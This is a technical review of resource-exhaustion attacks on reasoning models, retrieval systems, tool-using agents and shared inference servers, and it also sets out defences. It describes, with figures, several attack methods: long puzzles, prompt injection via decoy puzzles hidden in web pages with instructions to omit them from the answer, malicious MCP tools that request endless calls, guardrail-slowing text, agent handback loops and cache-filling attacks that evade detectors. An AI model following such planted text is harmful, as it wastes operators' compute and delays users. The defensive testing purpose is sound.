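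The predictor is only a rough guide. It correctly picks which of two new puzzles leads to more reasoning in about 71% of cases, and it does equally well for Qwen3-32B, a model it wasn't trained on. These figures exclude puzzles that reached the test's limit of 16,384 tokens. Liu and colleagues report a scoring time of 0.2 milliseconds, which seems to cover only the small network, since a pass through a 32-billion-parameter model takes longer.

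### What the headline figures compare

Liu and colleagues tested seven open models and three commercial ones: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Newer models have since replaced all three. They tested the open models on 150 puzzles from each version of the attack, three times each, but the commercial models on only 15 per version.

The 256-token version produced an average of 18,759 output tokens across the ten models. (The average for reasoning tokens alone is higher, at 19,263, because it leaves out two models that don't have a separate reasoning phase.) The size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison:

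| Compared with | Average output tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions | 1,158 | 16 times |
| SimpleBench, reasoning questions that people find easier than models do | 4,267 | 4.4 times |
| AIME 2024 | 11,926 | 1.6 times |
| Puzzles from Qwen3-8B without the training | 13,904 | 1.3 times |

Liu and colleagues report a gain of 6 to 7 times over benign requests, which matches a baseline that averages the first two rows. The gain over competition mathematics is much smaller. The last row shows that an ordinary small model asked for difficult puzzles achieves about three-quarters of the effect, so a tester can start with such puzzles and skip the training.

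Results also varied between models. GPT-5 averaged 6,783 tokens and MiniMax-M2 averaged 30,924, close to its limit of 32,768. Kimi-K2, one of the two models without a reasoning phase, used 2,688 tokens on the attack puzzles and 3,325 on AIME, so ReasoningBomb did not make it use more tokens than a hard question would.

The paper's abstract reports an output-to-prompt length ratio of 286.7, which comes from the 128-token version. Its prompts averaged about 60 tokens and led to 17,096 tokens of output. Ordinary SimpleQA questions also have a high ratio, 36, because they are short. The 256-token version produces longer answers and so costs the provider more, but its ratio is only 104 because its prompts are about three times as long. The ratio matters to an attacker who pays for input or has little room for it, but it is a poor measure of the damage on a plan that counts requests.

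### What the detectors missed

Liu and colleagues tried three checks on the 512-token version, with Qwen3-32B as the target. A perplexity filter flagged any prompt with higher perplexity than every SimpleQA question. GPT-4o then judged the prompt and, in a separate check, the first 2,000 tokens of the output. The two prompt checks together missed 99.8% of the attacks, the output check missed 98.7%, and all three combined missed 98.4%.

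That means the combined checks caught about seven of 450 runs and also flagged about one of 90 runs on AIME questions. These counts are too small to show that the checks are more likely to flag an attack than a hard mathematics question.

These detectors were weak against this kind of attack. One odd but legitimate question can set the perplexity threshold for all prompts. GPT-4o's instructions listed puzzles and complex reasoning tasks as normal, so a readable puzzle was likely to pass. The same prompt checks did catch every AutoDoS and Engorgio prompt. None of the checks counted tokens, although the attacks averaged 19,698 tokens and SimpleQA questions averaged 1,394. A token count would have easily separated the attacks from SimpleQA questions, but separating them from AIME questions would have been much harder.

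### Other ways to add reasoning

In *ExtendAttack*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hide extra work inside a real question by replacing some of its characters with number codes in different bases and adding a note that explains the code. The model decodes the characters one by one before it starts on the question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, OpenAI's o3 used 1,928 tokens instead of 757, about 2.5 times as many, and its accuracy stayed at about 98%.

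On harder questions the factor was smaller, at 1.5 on AIME 2024 and 1.2 on AIME 2025, because the baseline was much longer. The attack still added more tokens there than on HumanEval. Accuracy fell by one question out of 30 on AIME 2024 and by two on AIME 2025.

The attack depends on the explanatory note. On 150 tasks from a harder programming benchmark, Qwen3-32B averaged 5,340 tokens normally, 7,685 under attack and 5,347 when Zhu and colleagues removed the note. They suspect that without it the model guesses the missing characters from context. A service could use ordinary software to decode the characters before the prompt reaches the model, with very little computation. But Zhu and colleagues point out that a filter written for one format fails if the attacker changes the brackets. They didn't test any defences.

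Some attackers may not have a question to hide the work in. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for 20-token prompts that produce long answers, using only the length of the target's answers as feedback. There are too many combinations of tokens to try directly, so the search adjusts a list of 20 numbers. A fixed random matrix expands this list into 20 embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. The program replaces each embedding with the nearest token from an open model's dictionary and sends the resulting prompt to the target. It keeps the 20-number lists that led to the longest answers and tries new ones near them.

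Li and colleagues estimate that the search costs only $0.02 for DeepSeek-R1, $0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.44 for a model they call GPT-o4. But they counted an answer of 4,096 tokens as a success, which is a low bar for a reasoning model, since DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6,407 tokens on SimpleBench in the ReasoningBomb tests. ThinkTrap shows that very short prompts can lead to thousands of tokens of output, but not that they cost more than an ordinary reasoning question.

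ThinkTrap's prompts transferred poorly to most other models. Prompts made for a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, but often more than 4,096 on other models trained on the same answers. An operator whose model was trained on another model's reasoning should therefore test it with prompts made on related models.

*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack that needs the most access, because it uses the target's weights to find ten tokens to add to the end of a question. The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms. The first pulls the output towards a long example answer, counting only the 1% of tokens that depend most on the prompt. The second raises the probability of words that often open a new line of thought, such as "Wait". The third lowers the probability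 of the end token and of the marker that closes the reasoning.

Si and colleagues report that reasoning grew by a factor of 3 to 9 on two small models, while total output grew less. In the ninefold case, reasoning rose from 169 to 1,531 tokens and the visible answer shrank from 310 to 193. Total output and time both rose by a factor of 3.6, and energy by 3.2. They report that the suffixes also added computation on larger models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

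| Attack | Access to the target | Prompt | Growth in total output | Change in accuracy | Attacker's preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb | Black-box, after training against an open model | 60 to 375 tokens on average | 1.6 times AIME, 16 times SimpleQA | Not measured, and puzzles may have no solution | Train an 8-billion-parameter model once |
| ExtendAttack | Black-box | A real question with codes and a note | 1.2 to 2.5 times on o3 | From 7 points lower to 4 higher on o3 | Encode the text and tune how much of it to encode |
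| ThinkTrap | Black-box | 20 tokens | Up to the test limit of 4,096 tokens | Not measured | $0.02 to $0.44 in the cases priced |
| Excessive Reasoning Attack | White-box | A real question plus 10 tokens | 2.5 to 3.6 times | From 2 points lower to 22 higher | 1,000 search steps for each question |

The last row uses the results in which the model always picked its most likely token. The attack in that row is not worth preparing for a single use, since a search of 1,000 steps adds only one or two thousand tokens to an answer. To justify the search, the attacker would have to send the same question many times, which makes the attack easy to block.

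### Telling an attack from a hard question

A tester can't identify needless thinking from length alone. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 18,136 tokens on AIME and 21,538 on ReasoningBomb's 256-token puzzles. A threshold low enough to catch most of those attacks would probably also stop many legitimate mathematics questions.

If the attack modifies a real question, the tester can compare how many tokens the model uses with and without the added codes or suffix. Removing them should leave the task unchanged, so the attack caused the extra tokens. This also works for a suspicious request in a log, provided someone can recognise the added part.

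A self-contained puzzle has no original version to compare against. If it has a known answer, the tester can run it several times with progressively lower limits on reasoning tokens. Any tokens above the lowest limit that preserves accuracy were needless for that question. If it has no known answer, the tester can best compare it with questions of known difficulty, and should report how many more tokens it used than both easy and hard ones.

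Longer reasoning isn't always wasted, even when an attack causes it. In one of Si and colleagues' tests, the attack suffix raised a small model's score on 50 questions from 70% to 92%, while a random suffix raised it only to 76%. The exact gain is uncertain with so few questions, but a tester would be wrong to call all the added reasoning needless in this case. The attack still made the customer buy more reasoning than the model would normally have used.

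In a live service, the pattern across requests may be more informative than any single request. If an account sends only unrelated, very demanding puzzles and never follows up on the answers, that is a reason to check its spending. It isn't proof of an attack, because the account could belong to a teacher or a researcher testing models.

### Instructions, effort settings and enforced limits

An operator can ask for less reasoning in the system prompt, but the request is only text, so nothing stops the model if it keeps reasoning. An effort setting, such as low or medium, usually relies on learned length control, meaning the model was trained to reason less at lower settings. This can lower the typical cost but doesn't guarantee a maximum. A server-enforced limit guarantees a maximum because the server counts the tokens and stops the reasoning itself. The server can then insert the marker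 that closes the reasoning and let the model answer with what it has, or end the request with no answer.

Liu and colleagues gave Claude and Gemini a reasoning budget of 32,000 tokens and ran GPT-5 at medium effort. GPT-5 produced much less output under attack than the other two, but the researchers didn't vary the settings, so the difference may come from the model rather than the setting. An operator can't tell from these results how much protection a lower setting would give.

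A service that limits reasoning tokens also needs to limit total output. AutoDoS made Nemotron generate 20,154 tokens, of which only 927 were reasoning, so a reasoning budget of 1,000 tokens would have had almost no effect.

Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handles one request at a time and tested four limits on total output. They replaced a tenth of the ordinary requests with attacks. The amplification factors below follow from the attackers' share of the computing time.

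| Output limit in tokens | Attackers' share of computing time | Implied amplification factor | Fall in ordinary requests served per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 27% | 3.4 | 29% |
| 8,192 | 43% | 6.8 | 34% |
| 16,384 | 57% | 12 | 45% |
| 32,768 | 64% | 16 | 50% |

The lowest limit cuts the factor by almost four-fifths. The fall in ordinary requests appears to change less with the limit, partly because the replacement itself accounts for about ten points of it. Real servers batch requests, so their figures would differ.

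Li and colleagues argue that output limits give little protection. Ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute slowed their server even with a limit of 256 tokens, and only a limit of 128 kept it stable. But ten 256-token answers a minute is only about 43 tokens a second. A server that can't keep up with that would also struggle with ten ordinary requests a minute, so the result reflects the capacity of the server's four older GPUs more than the effectiveness of output limits.

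### What a limit costs in accuracy

The ordinary requests in Liu and colleagues' simulation were short factual questions, and a limit of 4,096 tokens would rarely cut off the answers. The same limit would probably cut off most of Qwen3-32B's answers to AIME problems, while o3's HumanEval answers, which average 757 tokens, would mostly fit. Gu and colleagues warn that such limits make services less useful and less fair, and here the customers with the hardest questions would be the ones affected.

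An operator can estimate the loss before setting a limit. Suppose a share q of ordinary requests needs more reasoning than the limit allows, and accuracy on those requests falls from a to b. Overall accuracy then falls by

q × (a − b)

If 5% of requests exceed the limit and accuracy on them drops from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by 2.5 points. The operator should report both drops, because the average doesn't show the 50-point drop for the users affected.

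Measuring this takes fairly little compute for an enforced limit, because answers that finish below the limit don't change. The tester can run a set of questions with known answers once without the limit, then rerun only the questions whose answers exceeded it. An instruction to be brief or a lower effort setting can change every answer, so the tester has to rerun the whole set.

Early stopping can also save tokens. The server checks provisional answers during the reasoning and stops once they no longer change. As with early exits in image classifiers, an attacker can defeat this by choosing the input, in this case a problem with contradictory conditions that keeps the answer changing. Early stopping can therefore reduce average token use, but capping the maximum still requires an enforced limit. The tester should also count how often the server stops on a wrong answer that further reasoning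 would have corrected.

All of these tests depend on an accurate token count, which can be hard to get when the reasoning is hidden. Liu and colleagues report 9,591 output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AIME, of which only 2,375 count as reasoning. That would leave about 7,200 tokens for presenting a three-digit answer, so the reasoning count may cover only a shortened version of the working. For a closed model, the tester should therefore check the budget against total billed tokens.

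## Testing documents, tools and agents that bring in outside text

If a service bills by the token, anyone who sends its model a long puzzle pays for the answer. An attacker can avoid the bill by putting the puzzle where someone else's application will read it, such as a web page, a shared document or the description of a tool. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The self-targeting argument doesn't apply here, because other users trigger the extra computation by asking ordinary questions.

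Suppose a company runs a free assistant that answers questions from web pages, and an attacker adds a paragraph to a public wiki. When a user asks about something the wiki covers, the assistant fetches the page and sends it to a hosted model with the question. The added paragraph causes the model to generate 7,000 more reasoning tokens than usual, which cost $0.35 at GPT-6 Astra's price.

| Party | Part in the request | Cost |
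|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Edits the page once | The effort of writing the text, however many people ask |
| Website | Serves the page | Nothing unusual |
| User | Asks a question | A longer wait, but no charge |
| Application operator | Sends the page and the question to the model | $0.35 more for each such question |
| Model provider | Runs the model | GPU time, which the operator's payment covers at least in part |

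If the application bills its users by the token, the $0.35 moves to the user. The attacker pays nothing per request in either case.

### A puzzle hidden in a page

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) plant a decoy puzzle that is harmless and unrelated to the user's question. The planted text includes instructions to solve the puzzle first and leave it out of the answer. The user sees a normal reply, and the extra work stays in the hidden reasoning.

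They first looked for puzzles that lead to a lot of reasoning. Across three models, a Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. They attribute this to models backtracking more on puzzles with many small steps that can be checked one by one. Making a decoy puzzle harder can reduce the amount of reasoning. When one version asked for the same calculation by several methods, the model skipped most of the work and assumed that the results agreed.

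A search then improves the decoy. A language model writes new versions, using successful earlier ones as examples, and the search scores each version by how many reasoning tokens it causes.

The attack has two variants. The context-agnostic variant uses a general text that an attacker can paste into any page. The context-aware variant adapts the puzzle to the page's subject, for example by presenting it as a landing simulation in an article about Mars. It takes more work per page and is harder to spot. Kumar and colleagues compared them on five questions with OpenAI's o1, which normally used 751 reasoning tokens:

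| Variant | Written by hand | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware | 1,711 tokens (2.3 times) | 5,850 tokens (7.8 times) |
| Context-agnostic | 7,313 tokens (9.7 times) | 13,555 tokens (18 times) |

The paper's highest factor for the general variant, 46, comes from a larger test with a much lower baseline. On 100 questions about short Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset, o1's reasoning rose from 162 to 7,435 tokens. On 100 questions from FreshQA, which come with much longer articles, it rose from 565 to 7,146, a factor of 13. The attack added roughly 7,000 tokens each time, so an operator can predict the loss better from the added tokens than from the factor. GPT-5's reasoning grew by factors of 20 and 6 on the same two datasets.

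Across nine models, accuracy on the factual questions in FreshQA changed by at most five points in either direction. On murder mysteries that the models had to solve from a story, accuracy fell by 2 to 14 points for eight of the nine, although Kumar and colleagues claim that it holds across all their datasets. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that the answers are unharmed.

The delay can be easy to notice. In one demonstration, ChatGPT took 11 seconds to answer a question using a clean document and 93 seconds using a poisoned version.

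Kumar and colleagues also ran the general variant at each of o1's effort settings. Lowering the effort from medium to low cut reasoning under attack by about a third, from 7,313 tokens to 4,940, but didn't prevent the attack. The ratio of reasoning under attack to reasoning on ordinary questions rose from 9.7 to 14.3, because ordinary reasoning fell by a larger proportion.

### What filtering and paraphrasing cost

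Three commercial or open tools for detecting unsafe prompts, including Llama Guard, flagged none of the decoy puzzles, because the puzzles contain nothing harmful. Kumar and colleagues concede that a defender who looks for unrelated puzzles can detect the attack fairly easily.

They also had GPT-4o process the retrieved text before the reasoning model saw it, either keeping only the relevant parts (filtering) or rewriting everything (paraphrasing). The figures are average numbers of reasoning tokens. MuSR is a set of stories that require deduction.

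| Test | Variant | No defence | Filtering | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, normally 751 tokens | Context-aware | 1,711 | 589 | 563 |
| FreshQA | Context-agnostic | 7,313 | 576 | 7,462 |
| MuSR, normally 544 tokens | Context-aware | – | 454 | 820 |
| MuSR | Context-agnostic | 3,710 | 3,034 | 250 |

Filtering worked against the general variant on FreshQA but failed on MuSR, while paraphrasing worked on MuSR but not on FreshQA. Since neither defence was better on both datasets, an operator has to test both defences on its own documents.

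Both defences can also make the answers less accurate. On MuSR, accuracy was 60% without an attack. With filtering, it fell to 30% or 40% under the context-aware attack (the paper gives both figures) and to zero under the general one. The answers under the general attack dealt only with the puzzle, which suggests that the filter kept the puzzle and removed the story. With paraphrasing, accuracy was 40% and 50% respectively. These figures are unreliable, because the paper reports 100% accuracy in the same test for the attacked model with no defence. On FreshQA every answer stayed correct, but there were only five questions, and o1 may have known the answers without the articles.

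Each defence adds a model call to every request, including harmless ones. On FreshQA, GPT-4o processed about 8,000 to 11,000 input tokens per question.

Kumar and colleagues also propose caching as a defence but do not test it. A cache can return a stored answer when a question repeats an earlier one or means nearly the same thing. The operator then pays for the decoy once instead of every time. Caching does little for questions that nobody repeats, and matching by meaning can return the answer to a slightly different question.

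A more promising suggestion is to set the limit on reasoning for each request using only the user's question, before the model reads any outside text, so that planted text can't raise it. But a short question about a long contract may need a lot of reasoning.

### Whether the application retrieves the planted document

Kumar and colleagues put their decoys directly into the text that the model received. A real attacker needs write access to a source the application uses, the application must retrieve the attacker's text, and the model must act on it. Models don't always act on it. DeepSeek-R1 used only about 1.4 to 2 times its normal reasoning on the MuSR stories.

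Retrieval is often the hardest of these conditions to meet. A typical system splits its documents into chunks, scores each chunk against the question and passes the few highest-scoring ones to the model. A decoy in a low-scoring chunk never reaches the model, so it doesn't add to the operator's costs.

*Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) treats retrieval as part of the attack, which it calls RA-ICA. Its best method had a 92% retrieval rate on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and multiplied a weighted token count by 2.52. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, it multiplied the count by 2.41. Documents that introduced contradictions raised the count most. These multipliers aren't comparable with OverThink's, which cover only reasoning tokens.

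Training a weaker variant of the attack raised its retrieval rate from 19% to 86%. Suppose 2% of an application's questions concern the attacker's topic, and each one that brings in the planted document costs 13 times as much as usual. The share of affected requests, p, is then 2% times the retrieval rate. By the formula 1 + p(A − 1), with A = 13, the bill grows by about 5% at the lower retrieval rate and 21% at the higher one.

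A tester can measure separately how often a planted document is retrieved and how much it adds to the cost of answering. The first run puts a harmless, marked document into a test copy of the index and counts how many real questions retrieve it. The second run uses only those questions and compares their cost with and without the document. If the two were measured together, a low cost across all questions could mean either that the model resists decoys or that it never received one.

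In the attack that *DRAINCODE* describes, someone publishes a poisoned collection of code on a platform such as Hugging Face, and a team adopts it as a source of examples for its coding assistant. When the assistant retrieves a snippet that contains the trigger, it places the snippet beside the unfinished code, and the model writes a longer completion. The attacker needs no access to the team's systems, but the attack works only if the team chooses that collection. A team could test for this before relying on a new collection by running a fixed set of coding tasks with and without it and comparing the length of the completions.

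### Tools that keep asking for another call

An agent calls a tool by writing a message with the tool's name and arguments. It then reads the reply and decides what to do next. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The agent learns what each tool does from a description its supplier wrote.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attacker runs one of these tool servers or impersonates an honest one, and changes only text that the agent reads. The altered tool requests a series of calls, each containing a long, useless list. The server reports progress after each call, requests a correction if the agent shortens the list, and returns the real result after the last call. The user usually still gets the right answer. An automated search tries small edits to the wording and keeps those that produce more calls and longer lists.

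On BFCL, a collection of tool-use tasks, Mistral Large normally generated 87 output tokens per query and 57,255 under attack, 658 times as many. The paper calls this the increase in cost per query, but the figure measures output tokens, not dollars. Another model generated more tokens under attack (85,037) but had the smallest increase, a factor of about 66, because it normally generated 1,298.

These tests limited each reply to 16,384 tokens, so in a single reply the attack could have multiplied Mistral's 87 tokens by at most 188. It exceeded that factor because the limit applied to each call separately, and six calls allow 98,304 tokens.

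The same thing happens with a much stricter limit. Suppose an operator caps each reply at 2,000 tokens and a tool leads the agent through 30 calls. No reply breaks the limit, but the task produces 60,000 tokens. With n calls and a limit of M tokens per reply, the output of a task can reach

n × M

so the limit M bounds nothing until something also limits n.

Input can add even more to the bill. If the agent sends its whole history with every call, the second call includes the first reply, the third includes the first two, and so on. The repeated text adds up to

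M × n(n − 1)/2

which is 870,000 input tokens for 30 calls. At the rates in Anthropic's example for Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the output costs $1.20 and the repeated input $3.48. (Discounts for cached input would reduce the second figure.) *Beyond Max Tokens* treats the growth of input as a secondary effect, which may be right for GPU load but can be wrong for a bill. Stopping the agent after 15 calls would halve the output and cut the repeated input by about three-quarters.

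The experiments ran in a simulator on tasks that need a single tool, so the factors may differ in a commercial agent. Even without the elaborate search, a hand-written version of the altered text produced about 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per query and worked on 50% to 89% of queries, which is strong enough for a first test.

Detectors almost never flagged the attack. A perplexity filter checked the user's query and the tool's first reply, but both scored below its threshold, which the researchers had set at the highest value among the original tool descriptions. Two safety models that reviewed the whole exchange flagged less than 3% of attacks, because nothing in it was unsafe. The researchers also limited tokens per session and tool calls, and report that the attack still succeeded in most runs by using up whatever the limits allowed. They consider this a failure of the limits, but an operator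 who wants to cap the bill can reasonably consider it a success, because the cost stayed within the limit.

*A2M* (September 2026), a study of malicious MCP tools, also includes attacks meant to cause repeated calls. The malicious tools can return partial data, a progress report or an error that seems to warrant a retry. Legitimate tools return these too, so a reviewer often can't identify the attack from one reply.

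Sometimes a tool's description contradicts itself. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a database tool that tells the agent to refresh its session immediately after connecting, although refreshing cancels the connection. An agent that writes and reruns its own code can keep connecting and refreshing indefinitely.

### Safety filters that reason and agents that delegate

Some operators add a guardrail, a separate model that checks each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out. *From Shield to Target* (2026) attacks guardrails that reason. The attacker plants text in a web page, a code repository or a tool's reply, and the guardrail reasons at length about every action that involves that text, so the agent has to wait each time.

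If the planted text stays in the agent's history, a single page can slow many later guardrail checks. For example, if the text lengthens each check from 200 to 2,000 tokens and the agent takes 20 more actions, the guardrail generates 36,000 extra tokens, none of which appear in a count of the agent's own output.

If the guardrail has a time limit, the operator must decide what happens when a check exceeds it. Blocking the action lets an attacker stop the agent, while allowing it lets the attacker bypass the safety check. Blocking is clearly better for risky actions such as payments. For harmless ones, a fast classifier that doesn't reason could take over the check.

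In systems with several agents, an attacker can also create a loop by making the agents hand a job back and forth. In *From Monoliths to Swarms* (August 2026), a shopping agent has to read customer reviews before it buys a product. A planted registration form asks for the agent's role and requires a second agent to take part. The second agent opens another of the attacker's pages, which names the first agent and tells the second to hand the job back to it. The resulting cycle ended the run with an error, so the attack harmed availability more than it ran up a bill, though a system that tolerated the cycle for longer would presumably pay more. The researchers assumed that the planted text was already in place, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could get it there.

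Limits on each agent don't cap the total work that one request can trigger. If every agent may delegate to three others, and delegation can go four levels deep, one request can start 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agent runs. With ten tool calls allowed per run, that request can trigger 1,210 calls without any agent exceeding its own limit.

### Checks for a whole task

The operator should give each task one budget that covers everything done on the user's behalf: input, output and reasoning tokens, guardrail checks, retries, paid tools and work delegated to other agents. Before each model call, the software should compare the remaining budget with the call's maximum possible cost and lower its output limit if necessary. If the software checks only afterwards, the task can exceed its budget by the cost of a full reply, or of ten full replies if ten calls run at once.

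The token budget should depend on the type of task. A query that normally takes 87 output tokens can still grow 690-fold under a budget of 60,000, but only 23-fold under a budget of 2,000. Testers can check records of ordinary tasks to see how many a given budget would cut short. When the budget runs out, the agent can return what it has or ask the user whether to continue, but it must not restart with a fresh budget.

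Tool calls and delegation need their own limits, because an agent can waste a lot of time on steps that take little compute. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes planted text that makes a web agent refresh a page endlessly, and each refresh may use few tokens. A limit on calls to the same tool is simple to enforce. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), ChatGPT allowed only ten calls in a test where a tool's replies kept prompting it to call the same tool again. When an agent delegates work, the new agent should draw on the first agent's budget and inherit a count of how many levels deep it is. Testers can check these limits with a tool whose replies always prompt another call and a pair of agents that always hand the job back to each other, confirming that both tasks stop where they should.

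Someone should read each tool description before the agent can use it, looking for instructions to call other tools, requests for repeated calls, and long arguments the tool doesn't need. The operator should store the approved text and block the tool if the text changes. These checks can't catch a server that sends normal replies during the review and different ones later, so the software should also log calls and tokens for each tool. For a suspicious tool, the tester can build a simple substitute that returns the same final result immediately. If the agent makes one call with the substitute and six with the original, the original caused the five extra calls.

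The log should record the source and version of every document chunk that entered a request. Suppose one page appears in 30 of the 50 most expensive requests of the day but in only 1% of all requests. The page may simply cover a difficult subject, so the investigator should read it and rerun some of those questions without it. If the page contains a decoy, the operator has to remove it from the search index and any caches, because blocking the users who asked the questions would not help.

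## Testing a server that many users share

A hostile prompt or a decoy in a web page makes a server do extra work while it is also answering other users. How long those users wait depends on how the server divides its memory and the order in which it handles requests.

### How one request delays another

A very long answer occupies one place in the batch, but short requests can still use the others because the server refills free places after every step.

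Memory is harder to share, because each running request holds its part of the KV cache until it finishes. The server admits a waiting request only if enough memory is free. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that vLLM, an open-source serving program, admits requests in order of arrival by default, so if the first one in the queue doesn't fit, vLLM doesn't consider those behind it. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking.

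According to Kwon and colleagues' figures, a 40-gigabyte GPU running OPT-13B can cache about 15,000 tokens. Seven requests of 2,048 tokens each take up 14,336, leaving room for about 660 more. If the next request has a 1,000-token prompt, it must wait, and a 50-token question queued behind it must wait too, even though it would fit.

The running requests can also run out of memory, because they all keep growing. The server then preempts one, removing it from the batch to free its memory. vLLM usually picks the most recently admitted request, which may belong to an honest user. vLLM's newer design discards that request's cache, puts the request at the front of the waiting list and later recomputes the prompt and every token generated so far. When memory is almost full, a few extra tokens for one user can therefore make the server recompute thousands for another.

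### Whether long answers harm other users

Wang and colleagues argue that attacks that only lengthen answers are "largely ineffective" against modern servers. They ran Qwen3-8B on one Nvidia L40S GPU, sixteen requests at a time. Half to three-quarters of the requests were LoopLLM prompts, which trap a model in repetition. Honest users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

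Their explanation is that a looping request delays others mainly while the server processes its prompt. If memory is free and the server has some spare capacity, the average delay that one hostile request adds to another user's first token is at most

T / B

where T is the time to process the hostile prompt and B is the number of places in the batch. With T at 100 milliseconds and B at 16, that is about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer gets.

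The argument depends heavily on the server having free memory. In a separate measurement by Wang and colleagues, sixteen simultaneous requests used at most 9% of the cache, so the LoopLLM test may never have come close to filling it. The same kind of attack did much more harm in their main experiments, where LoopLLM raised the average wait for a first token on Qwen3-8B from 0.15 to 1.8 seconds. ExtendAttack, which hides number codes in a question, raised it from 0.08 to 13.3 seconds on a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

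The paper therefore gives good reason not to infer other users' delay from the length of one answer. It also partly supports Yan and colleagues' claim that a crafted prompt affects only its own answer, but only while the cache has room. Long answers can themselves fill the cache, and they add to the bill even if nobody else has to wait.

### Fill and Squeeze

Wang and colleagues' attack, Fill and Squeeze, targets the server's memory. In the Fill phase, the attacker requests long answers until the cache is nearly full and new requests have to queue. In the Squeeze phase, the attacker sends shorter requests to keep memory use near the limit, so the server repeatedly preempts requests and recomputes them. The attacker can't see the server's memory but can estimate how full it is from the pauses between tokens, which lengthen as the cache fills.

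The main tests used vLLM 0.11.2 on a single L40S with 48 gigabytes of memory. These are the averages for honest users of Qwen3-8B, with the attacker's costs at the low token prices that Wang and colleagues assume:

| Attack | Wait for first token | Slowest 1% wait at least | Time per later token | Attack requests | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s | 0.27 s | 35 ms | – | – |
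| LoopLLM | 1.8 s | 58 s | 114 ms | 295 | $0.80 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s | 12 s | 80 ms | 529 | $0.92 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | 11 s | 400 s | 194 ms | 180 | $0.75 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts | 36 s | 409 s | 182 ms | 73 | $0.42 |

With plain prompts, the slowest 1% of requests add at least 4 seconds to the 11-second average, so a typical user may have waited much less.

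The paper claims that Fill and Squeeze makes honest users wait 20 to 280 times as long for a first token as earlier attacks do. The paper's results show a smaller advantage over the strongest earlier attack on each model. With ExtendAttack prompts, Fill and Squeeze multiplied the wait by 20 on Qwen3-8B, by 10 on Gemma3-12B and by only 1.2 on the DeepSeek model. With plain prompts, it made the wait 68 to 743 times as long as with no attack. The paper also claims that Fill and Squeeze cuts the attacker's cost by 30% to 40%, but on the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone cost a cent less.

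Both phases contribute to the delay. In separate runs on Qwen3-8B, the full attack raised the average wait to 12.1 seconds and Fill alone raised it to 3.6 seconds, while Squeeze alone left it at about a tenth of a second. Fill alone caused more preemptions than the full attack (854 versus 268), so an operator who watches only the preemption count could misjudge which is worse.

On SGLang, another open-source serving program, simpler attacks sometimes did more damage than Fill and Squeeze. Users of Gemma3-12B waited an average of 267 seconds under LoopLLM and 212 under Fill and Squeeze. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SGLang reserving memory for the maximum answer length, up to 4,096 tokens, when it admits a request. On a server with a 15,000-token cache, three requests at that maximum would reserve 12,288 tokens and leave no room for a fourth, even if each answer were one word long.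 A lower output limit should therefore help on SGLang even before anyone generates a long answer.

The attack needs a server that shares its cache among users, handles requests strictly in arrival order and sets no memory limit per user. At a fixed strength, it did little harm once the model ran across eight GPUs. It did not delay the first token for users of Llama-3.1-8B, but each later token took 54 milliseconds instead of 32. Wang and colleagues attribute this model's resilience to its tendency to stop early and to the 8,192-token context limit in their tests. They consider such limits unsustainable because customers want long contexts. However, an operator can limit output without limiting input to the same length, though long prompts also take up cache.

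The researchers tested the memory estimate on a live commercial service, but did not test the attack there. The estimate's accuracy fell from 87% in the laboratory to 68% when the service spread requests over two copies of the model. Sending tokens to users in larger groups would hide the pauses and make the attack less efficient.

### Why a small rise in work can cause a long wait

A server doesn't need to run out of memory for delays to grow sharply. Suppose it can handle 10 requests a second and receives 7. In the simplest queueing model, the mean response time, including the wait, is

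1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the server can handle per second and λ is the number that arrive. Here that is 1 / (10 − 7), or 0.33 seconds. If an attack raises the average work per request by 35%, the server can handle only 10 / 1.35, or about 7.4, requests a second, and the mean response time rises to about 2.5 seconds.

| Rise in average work | Share of capacity in use | Mean response time |
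|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.33 s |
| 10% | 77% | 0.48 s |
| 20% | 84% | 0.75 s |
| 35% | 94.5% | 2.5 s |
| 40% | 98% | 7 s |
| 43% or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing |

The model assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that service times follow an exponential distribution (many short and a few long), and that a single server handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. It also assumes that the queue has no length limit and that nobody gives up waiting. The figures are long-run averages, and a queue this close to capacity takes minutes to reach them.

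An attack would probably break the assumption about service times. If 5% of requests take eight times as much work as usual, average work rises by the same 35%, but the long requests also delay those behind them. The standard formula for this mixture gives a mean delay of about 5.4 seconds instead of 2.5. The effect is smaller on a server with continuous batching, which handles many requests together. An operator should therefore use the example to see roughly how much spare capacity is needed, and measure the actual delays.

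### Pushing work from small devices to a shared server

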